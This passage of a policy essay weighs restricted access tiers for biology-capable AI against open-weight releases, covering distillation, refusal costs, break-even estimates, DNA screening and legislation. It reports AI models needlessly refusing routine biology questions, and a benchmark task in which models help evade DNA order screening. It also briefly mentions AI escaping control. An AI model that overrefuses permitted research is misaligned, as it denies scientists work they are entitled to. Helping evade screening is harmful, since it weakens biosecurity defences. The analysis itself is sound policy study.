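Pilz and colleagues also warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that defenders can't compensate even with a superior model. In their example, defenders with a very capable protein model still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. They therefore also recommend controls on physical inputs, such as laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA, which work without any lead in AI.

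General defences are useful even if they arrive after the ability that prompted them. If mandatory screening takes three years, it will be too late for the models that first caused concern, but it will work against people using any later model, including open ones. These projects take longer than the lag, which is a reason to start them early rather than abandon them. It also means that little of a three-year project's benefit can be credited to a tier that delayed one model by six months.

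Governments might not act until something goes wrong. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the public dislikes paying to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly after a small one. He isn't campaigning against open weights, partly because he expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so that a minor attack would prompt governments to act before a catastrophic one became possible.

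With the earlier numbers, the small disaster would probably not arrive in time to serve as a warning. If AI doubled the chance of success from 1% to 2%, and people made two attempts a year, the chance of a successful attack in the following year would be only about 4%. Alexander calls this the strongest counterargument, but he expects AI to increase the number of attempts as well. He also thinks AI-assisted hacking will alarm governments first. Failed or foiled attempts could also alert them, but waiting for a first attack would waste much of an adaptation window.

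### Can a tier slow down copying?

Restricting a closed model might lengthen the lag before open-weight models match it. Developers can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Rivals can use it to acquire some of a closed model's abilities without paying for all the research behind them. If the closed model's most useful answers were available only inside an access tier, rivals would have fewer of them to copy.

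American companies allege that Chinese developers of open-weight models have done this on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and alleges that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

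In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet against its models. On 8 September, US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

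The companies alleging distillation compete with those they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian describes distillation as a common industry technique and the allegations as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

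Even if every allegation is true, nobody has shown publicly how much distillation shortens the lag. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. There is some reason to think distillation matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Distillation could help explain how companies with far less computing power stay only months behind, but so could talented researchers, published methods and efficient engineering. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported in November that distillation was broadening and could weaken the effect of American chip controls.

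An access tier would make bulk copying harder. Collecting 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts takes an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. In a tier with 1,000 accounts, it would take 16,000 per account, and the developer would know which institution held each one. But someone who wanted to copy only the biology might need far fewer exchanges. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. Spread across those 1,000 accounts, that would be 150 each, which would be much harder to notice.

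The bigger limitation is that rivals can still copy the public model. According to Anthropic, the three companies wanted coding, reasoning and tool-use skills, not biology. Those general skills probably account for much of a model's usefulness in biology, and developers sell them to everyone. When OpenAI's restricted model is only slightly more capable than its public one, as in June, rivals can still get most of what they would want from the public one.

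A tier does protect the answers that the public model refuses to give, because a rival can't train on them without getting into the tier or past the public safeguards. But this protection depends on the public model's refusals, and GPT-5.5's were far from complete.

People can also get a model's answers by buying them from other users. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily but have more trouble with rivals who buy other people's conversations with a model. OpenAI requires GPT-Rosalind customers to use it only for internal work, which should help against this if the institutions enforce the rule.

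If all these measures lengthened the lag from four months to six, the tier in the example would prevent 0.021 successes a year instead of 0.014. That gain would be worthwhile, but no published evidence shows that a biology tier lengthens the lag. Measures that protect the public model from copying, such as detecting coordinated accounts, would probably lengthen it more than a tier would.

### A delay chosen by an open developer

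Developers of open-weight models can also lengthen the lag by waiting before they publish. In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time, which amounted to a short-lived access tier.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the newsletter *The Batch*, contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. A short delay can help in computer security because defenders can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Z.ai claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Each flaw that software makers fixed during the two weeks left attackers with one fewer to exploit using the published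 model.

Few repairs in biology are that quick. If every open-weight developer waited an extra two weeks before publishing, the lag in the example would grow from four months to about four and a half, and the tier would avert 0.016 successes a year rather than 0.014. Two weeks might be enough to test a model for dangerous biological abilities, but not to do much about them.

Other open models also limit what one developer's delay can achieve. *The Batch* reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored 60 points on a general index, and Moonshot had planned to release Kimi K3's weights in July. Z.ai's delay therefore withheld little general ability but more hacking skill, because GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. A similar delay for biology would be useful only if the new model were clearly better at biology than every open model already available.

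Still, the episode shows that an open developer will sometimes delay a release for safety, even when competitors don't. Z.ai itself announced the delay, gave defenders early access and published the scores behind its concern. A longer delay of the same kind would give people working on biodefense more time, but it would also put the developer at a greater commercial disadvantage, because a rival can take the lead within weeks.

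### When is it worth opposing an open release?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons are a serious danger. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he estimates that publishing such models would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which they exist only as closed models with strong safeguards. He still thinks people mainly worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against open releases.

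This estimate averages mostly uneventful years with a small chance of catastrophe. Greenblatt starts from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, and thinks open models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so his larger figure also depends on the increase being above 0.1 points and on the possibility of worse pandemics or of one attack inspiring others. He calls the estimate quite uncertain.

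If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year would be an annual loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. But he also gives roughly a 30% chance that future AI systems will escape human control, and he believes open models reduce this danger because outside safety researchers can examine and retrain them, and because they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He therefore thinks publishing is probably beneficial overall at this level, but he wouldn't campaign for it because the loss of life would be large and the benefit is uncertain.

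His estimate gives a rough idea of what a delay might be worth. If open models at this level cause 100,000 expected deaths a year, withholding them all for four months would avert about 33,000 deaths, and for eight months about 67,000. Leakage from closed models would lower both figures. We can't credit an access tier with this whole benefit, because the estimate compares a world with such open models to one without them.

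Readers questioned whether Greenblatt's numbers were too low or too high. Vasco Grilo calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, or about 2.4 million people a year at today's population. Greenblatt's figure would add about 4% to that, and Grilo didn't know whether this was too little or too much. Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal estimates, based on surveys of experts, that weren't yet public.

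One reader who replied to *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* on the forum LessWrong thought 0.1% was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to do great damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of capable terrorists greatly reduces the risk, but thought it hard to be confident that nobody would make a slightly competent attempt, and a few such attempts would be enough to support his estimate.

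One reader also questioned the benefits of releasing the largest open models, having found little sign that safety researchers used them, and said researchers mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could hold back large models without losing much safety research and publish only small ones, which reach dangerous levels of capability later. Someone replied that researchers were already using somewhat larger models and would probably move to even larger ones.

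Greenblatt says that open weights would be much less valuable if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. An access tier that let outside researchers retrain a model and study its internal workings would therefore weaken one of the main reasons for publishing weights. Biology tiers such as OpenAI's serve a different group and don't provide this access.

Greenblatt expects publishing weights to become harmful once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by 1.5 times, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. In biology, he thinks the risk will be much higher once models can significantly accelerate research into new biological weapons. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes a similar ability, which access tiers may soon have to withhold. Greenblatt guesses that large companies and governments won't want to publish models this capable, but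 he allows that they could underestimate what a model can do. If a single developer published such a model without realising how capable it was, the adaptation window for novel weapons would close.

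## Weighing protection against cost, and choosing what to restrict

An access tier can prevent some attacks and still be a bad policy if it delays enough useful research. Legitimate biologists bear most of the burden because they vastly outnumber would-be attackers. They lose time when a model refuses to answer a harmless question, when they apply for access and when they have to switch to another tool.

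### What refusals cost researchers

The September 2026 comparison on bede.im came out of ordinary research. Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about clinical metagenomics, the sequencing of all genetic material in a patient's sample to identify the microbes present, while open models answered it well. Bede Constantinides, who wrote the post, had already found Claude's safeguards erratic. In a single week, an Opus model declined to define a basic genomics term but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

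Joshua Quick, the biologist who graded the answers, also wrote the question. One prompt and one judge are too few to establish how often Opus 5.5 refuses routine work.

SecureBio has better evidence on the frequency of needless refusals because it regularly reruns BioTIER, which includes 144 prompts that a model should answer for anyone. On 29 October 2026, Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of these. A week later it answered 56.7%, because Anthropic had changed the filters around the model. Its refusal rate on hazardous prompts stayed near 99%, so many of the earlier refusals added no measurable safety on this test.

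Even after the change, Opus 5.5 declined about 62 of the 144 prompts. Some of these prompts were written to come close to risky subjects, so it would probably decline a biologist's typical question less often. Grok 4.7 answered between 97% and 99% of the same prompts, but it also answered about a fifth of the hazardous prompts.

Researchers still have to finish their work when a model refuses to help. Constantinides and Quick advise biologists whose field triggers Claude's filters to find a backup model, and an open-weight model is an obvious choice. Switching doesn't directly add danger when the researcher is honest. But a laboratory that gets used to running its own model has a tool that no developer can monitor, and a staff member who later turned to misuse could use it too.

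Displacement can therefore reduce a tier's protection. In the earlier monitoring example, a developer averted 0.01 successful attacks a year, assuming that 40% of attempts began on its service. If excessive refusals led a fifth of those attackers to start elsewhere, the developer would avert only 0.008 a year.

Some scientists look for a way around the restriction instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a September report in which Anthropic said "working scientists" had circumvented its biosecurity safeguards, including its blocks on certain regions. Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm. If many honest users evade a restriction, investigators have more cases to clear before they find a dangerous one.

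Refusals also affect people working on defences. In the earlier example, a tier that delayed better checks on DNA orders by four months would cancel out the protection it provides in a year. Free access for biodefence projects reduces this harm, but only for those the developer has heard of and approved.

Access restrictions weigh most on small laboratories and those outside the United States. Teran observes that the leading companies' life-science products offer advanced biological AI mainly through managed programmes for large organisations. A drug company already has lawyers, security staff and a formal channel for reporting misconduct, while a four-person laboratory may have none of these. Laboratories outside the United States couldn't apply for GPT-Rosalind until September 2026, almost five months after its launch. Open-weight models take about that long to catch up, so some honest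 scientists waited nearly as long for the restricted model as they would have for an open equivalent.

### Steps for deciding

A developer or government could make the decision in six steps:

1. List the abilities the tier withholds, one at a time.
2. Find the best open alternative for each ability, including ordinary software and other companies' public models.
3. Estimate how long the open alternative will trail, how many would-be misusers will get the restricted help anyway, and how much that help adds to their chance of success.
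4. Compare the protection with the cost to legitimate users, after subtracting any monitoring the developer loses through displacement.
5. Keep the restriction, narrow it to fewer requests, relax it, or replace it with a measure that works whichever model people use.
6. Name the event that will reopen the decision, such as the release of an open model that matches the restricted one on a private test.

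The list covers each ability separately because the same model can offer nothing beyond open-weight models for some work and be far ahead of them for other work. A single decision about "biology" would restrict either too much or too little.

It helps to decide how much risk is acceptable before looking at test results, because someone who sets the limit afterwards can justify almost any decision. Several experts told Teran that researchers have produced many evaluations without first agreeing on limits, and that the results can't guide policy until those limits exist.

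The comparison in step 4 needs protection and cost in the same units. One way to do this is to ask how harmful an average successful attack would have to be for the restriction to pay for itself:

**Break-even harm = yearly cost of the restriction ÷ successes averted per year**

Suppose a restriction takes ten hours a year from each of 10,000 researchers. If their time is worth $100 an hour, the restriction costs $10 million a year. If it averts 0.014 successes a year, it breaks even when each success would cause about $710 million in harm.

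The next table applies this to three kinds of help. All the inputs are invented, and leakage is 30% in each case.

| | Troubleshooting that open models nearly match | Multi-step design work | Help with novel threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Restricted model's advantage | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point | 3 percentage points |
| Successes averted per year | 0.0014 | 0.014 | 0.0042 |
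| Yearly cost to researchers | $50 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Break-even harm | About $36 billion | About $710 million | About $240 million |

Restricting help with novel threats has the lowest break-even point, even though it averts fewer successes than restricting design work, because very few legitimate scientists need such help. Restricting help with troubleshooting has the highest, because nearly every laboratory needs it and the restricted model adds almost nothing to what an open one offers.

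The possibility of a pandemic changes this calculation. Greenblatt's figure of 30 million deaths from COVID-19, at $1 million per life, comes to $30 trillion. If one successful attack in a hundred caused a pandemic of that size, the average harm per successful attack would be at least $300 billion, and all three restrictions would be worth their cost. Anyone who takes such pandemics seriously could therefore end up restricting every ability in which the closed model has even a tiny lead.

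This argument is limited by displacement, because refusals can push users to models the developer can't monitor. In the table, restricting troubleshooting prevents an expected 0.0014 successful attacks a year. If the lost monitoring allowed another 0.002, the restriction would increase the expected number of successful attacks, and it would be a mistake however harmful an attack might be. The restriction on design work would keep most of its benefit after the same loss.

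### Troubleshooting that open models match

The best open-weight models probably trail the best closed model by less than ten points on written virology troubleshooting, and they answer most questions. Withholding this kind of help from the public mainly inconveniences people who would rather not use an open model.

A developer could relax the restriction by answering ordinary troubleshooting questions for any customer, keeping records, and continuing to refuse questions about the most dangerous pathogens. BioTIER's tags for regulated organisms would help with this. Anthropic's adjustment to Opus 5.5 suggests that a developer can allow more harmless questions and still refuse hazardous ones, though the newly allowed questions were safer than much of what a tier covers.

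The weak point is the assumed advantage of 0.1 percentage points. It may be about right for novices, who mostly fail for other reasons, but nobody has measured how much a better model helps a trained scientist who means harm. If such people account for a large share of attempts and gain a full percentage point, the restriction looks worthwhile again. A trial with trained participants should therefore be a reason to reconsider the decision, as should a new closed model that performs much better than open-weight models on private tests.

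### Multi-step design work

Models that carry out a series of steps with software tools are harder to replace. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three tasks related to making DNA: designing DNA fragments that would join up correctly, writing instructions for a laboratory robot, and getting past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Biologists with relevant experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks, and every model outscored the median biologist on each task it answered.

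The table shows average scores on the two tasks with wide legitimate use. Each score includes partial credit and leaves out refused attempts.

| Task | Human experts | Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | GPT-5.4 (closed) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 33% | 75% | 76% | 91% | 94% |
| Instructing a laboratory robot | 20% | 73% | 57% | 73% | 100% |

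The open models trailed clearly in fragment design, but Kimi K2.5 equalled GPT-5.4 on the robot task. A developer comparing only those two models would find that restricting GPT-5.4's help with fragment design withheld capability beyond what Kimi K2.5 offers, but restricting its help with the robot task did not.

Small gaps between models add up when a project needs several steps. If we treat the scores as chances of success, which is only roughly right because they include partial credit, Kimi K2.5 would complete both tasks 55% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94% of the time. That is a gap of 39 points, compared with 19 and 27 on the separate tasks. Help with a whole project may therefore be worth restricting even when help with each step isn't.

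Liu and colleagues suggest that developers offer help with fragment design and robot control through access tiers, and limit help with evading DNA screening "across the board". This difference makes sense because many biologists design fragments and run robots, while almost nobody except the people who test screening systems has a good reason to practise evading them. A restriction that affects so few legitimate users is worth having even if it prevents very little harm, and the testers could get access through a separate arrangement.

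But a total block would be hard to achieve. Three recent closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every request in the evasion task, while the two open-weight models rarely refused anything. Liu and colleagues also want safeguards for open models, including removing hazardous material from training data. Until developers of open models adopt such safeguards, blocking closed models can solve only part of the problem.

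Their advice to tier fragment design is more debatable. They acknowledge that an expert would normally use dedicated design software or work by hand, and that having to write code probably held the human participants back. The best open alternative for this task alone may be familiar design software rather than a language model. Three of the Claude models refused more than half of the fragment-design attempts, so restricting the task could inconvenience many people who already have another way to do it.

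A narrower tier would suit this kind of work better. The public could get help with individual steps, while only vetted users could have the model plan and carry out long projects in the more sensitive areas of biology. This restriction should be reconsidered when an open model completes a comparable project, because scores on individual steps might not show that it can. The models tested in ABC-Bench are several generations old, so anyone using its results now should first repeat the comparison with current models.

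### Help with novel threats

If a restricted model becomes able to give serious help with novel biological weapons, the best open-weight alternative will probably be months behind, and a successful attack could cause extreme harm. Few honest researchers need this help, so a developer can restrict it much more tightly than help with troubleshooting.

A strict tier would admit named individuals for stated projects, rather than every authorised scientist at an approved company. It would also keep real-time blocking, unlike GPT-Rosalind's June version. These measures cost more per user, but they are easier to afford for a few hundred users than for tens of thousands.

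The restriction still wouldn't stop everyone. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an August report in which RAND sorted possible attackers into six profiles. Cutting off information and materials may block a lone person with little training, but it mostly can't block a state programme, which other governments have to deter. A tier for novel threats would matter most against groups in between, which have enough skill to use the help but can't build a comparable model themselves.

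Teran notes that companies such as Isomorphic Labs, which develops AI for drug design, increasingly keep their models and data private. This may prevent some misuse, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know what the models can do. A developer that restricts help with novel threats should let independent evaluators test the model, because otherwise nobody outside the company could tell when an open model had matched it.

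An open release that might pass the danger threshold should trigger an immediate review. Evidence that an open model is only one generation behind should also trigger one, because protective measures take longer to build than open developers take to catch up.

### Measures that work with any model

When an open model matches the restricted one, a government can replace the lost protection with checks that don't depend on which model people use. RAND's report proposes nine overlapping defences and focuses on events at least ten times as large as COVID-19. Some would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

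DNA synthesis screening is the most developed of these checks. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and confirm who the customer is. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new screening policy, 15 months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

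An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

But the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so suppliers that sell only to them have little reason to pay for screening. A future president can also revise the policy. NTI wants Congress to extend the screening requirement to every supplier.

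A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026, S. 3741, would do much of this. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen both orders and customers, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AIP's legislative tracker, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no further action as of April. A House bill with a similar aim followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

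Neither bill had passed by mid-November, when NTI urged Congress to combine them and pass the result early in its next term. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In July 2026 the House passed a separate bill on screening standards, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*.

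Screening appears to be good value. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite an analysis for the United Kingdom that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect broadly similar results in the United States. Hovde and Weathers work for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) writes that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen in order to sell to American customers.

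The philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio has targets for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening orders and 90% of suppliers recognising dangerous orders in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screened, 90% of those reliably caught dangerous orders, and buyers chose suppliers at random, screening would stop 72% of dangerous orders. In the earlier example, stopping 72% of otherwise successful attacks would avert about 0.062 attacks a year, over four times as many as the tier averts.

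That figure is optimistic because would-be misusers don't choose suppliers at random, and some attacks wouldn't need synthetic DNA. Joshua and colleagues also warn that new laboratory techniques and AI agents have made some current screening methods inadequate on their own. They still expect better screening to work, but say they would give it a lower priority if it stopped being effective. Sentinel Bio is also starting a programme to secure contract laboratories, automated laboratories and supplies of live pathogens.

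Controls on data act before anyone trains a model. Proposals such as Biosecurity Data Levels would limit access to the most hazardous new results, which would affect every developer without access, whether or not they planned to publish weights. The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research places few restrictions on this area. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including building models that could design new organisms, unless the work involves a country or other entity of concern.

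Testing before an open release is the last chance to act on the model itself. A useful test has to cover what people could do after removing the model's refusals and training it further. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry out the tests. Because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than setting up a new industry of private assessors.

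| Measure | When it acts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | When someone turns a digital design into physical DNA | Suppliers without federally funded customers, and threats that don't need synthetic DNA |
| Data controls | Before a developer trains a model | Data that is already public |
| Testing before open release | Before anyone can download the weights | Limited testing capacity, and developers outside the rules |

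Once an open model offers at least as much help as a trusted-access tier, screening is the most useful replacement for the tier because it still works after the model is released. Data controls and testing can only prevent or delay the next release.

### Whether the law reaches open weights

No US federal law gives the government broad authority over AI, as the Congressional Research Service confirmed on 16 November 2026. The new DNA policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but doesn't necessarily cover developers of the models that produce the designs.

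Congress is considering stronger measures. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation says the July version would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, lists a revised FRONTIER Act among three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. None of the three is law.

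Approval before release suits open weights much better than a power to suspend deployment. The developer of a closed model can obey a suspension order by switching off its service, but the publisher of an open model can't delete other people's copies. The same problem arose with SB-1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to build in a "full shutdown" capability, which provoked debate about its effect on open-source development (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

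Revenue thresholds could leave other gaps. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft behind the FRONTIER Act covered only frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million, and ArcaMax reported that the draft's main duties applied above $500 million. Similar thresholds in a final law would cover a large American company that published weights, but would miss a small start-up with a capable model and probably most university groups that build biological design models.

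American law also has limited reach over Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Congress could restrict companies that host those models in the United States, but people could still download the weights from elsewhere. CFG reported in 2025 that China's own rules for generative AI covered both open and closed models but focused on areas such as content control and intellectual property. Licence terms offer little help. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes.

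The EU's AI Act applies to open-weight models. It exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not the most capable ones, which it treats as posing systemic risk. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice advises developers to adopt core safety measures before release. CFG notes that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

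A developer deciding on an access tier shouldn't assume that a law will keep comparable open-weight models off the internet. Even a strong American law would take time to pass and would leave existing models in circulation.

### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Supporters of openness can point to existing benefits. For Constantinides and Quick, open models were a cheap backup when a closed one refused. No company can withdraw a downloaded model, change its filters overnight or deny a laboratory access because of where the laboratory is. CFG cites GitHub figures showing nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost double the previous year's number, and rapid growth in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

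The wider economic case for open-weight models relies on analogies, because few studies have measured their value directly. CFG cites estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. The strategic argument is that if American companies make their models hard for scientists to use, more scientists may come to depend on Chinese ones. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's frontier-model strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

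CFG accepts many of these benefits but still argues for restricting a model until there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable. It points out that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far doesn't show that the models are safe, since their abilities are growing quickly. Liu and colleagues add that agents can now match or beat experts on practical tasks as well as written questions, which lowers the expertise that misuse requires.

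The best argument for caution is that unnecessary restrictions are easier to correct than the release of a dangerous open-weight model. Anthropic substantially reduced Opus 5.5's unnecessary refusals within a week, but nobody can add a refusal to a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. When the evidence is unclear, a developer loses less by delaying a safe model for six months than by publishing a dangerous one six months too early.

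This argument applies to publishing weights, however, and doesn't justify keeping every access tier strict. A developer can relax a tier for one ability, watch how people use it for three months and tighten it again if the results are bad. It can't take back the answers it gave, but it can limit the damage by not giving more. For abilities that open models already match, a monitored trial would add little risk and would give scientists a reason to stay on a service where the developer can still notice misuse.
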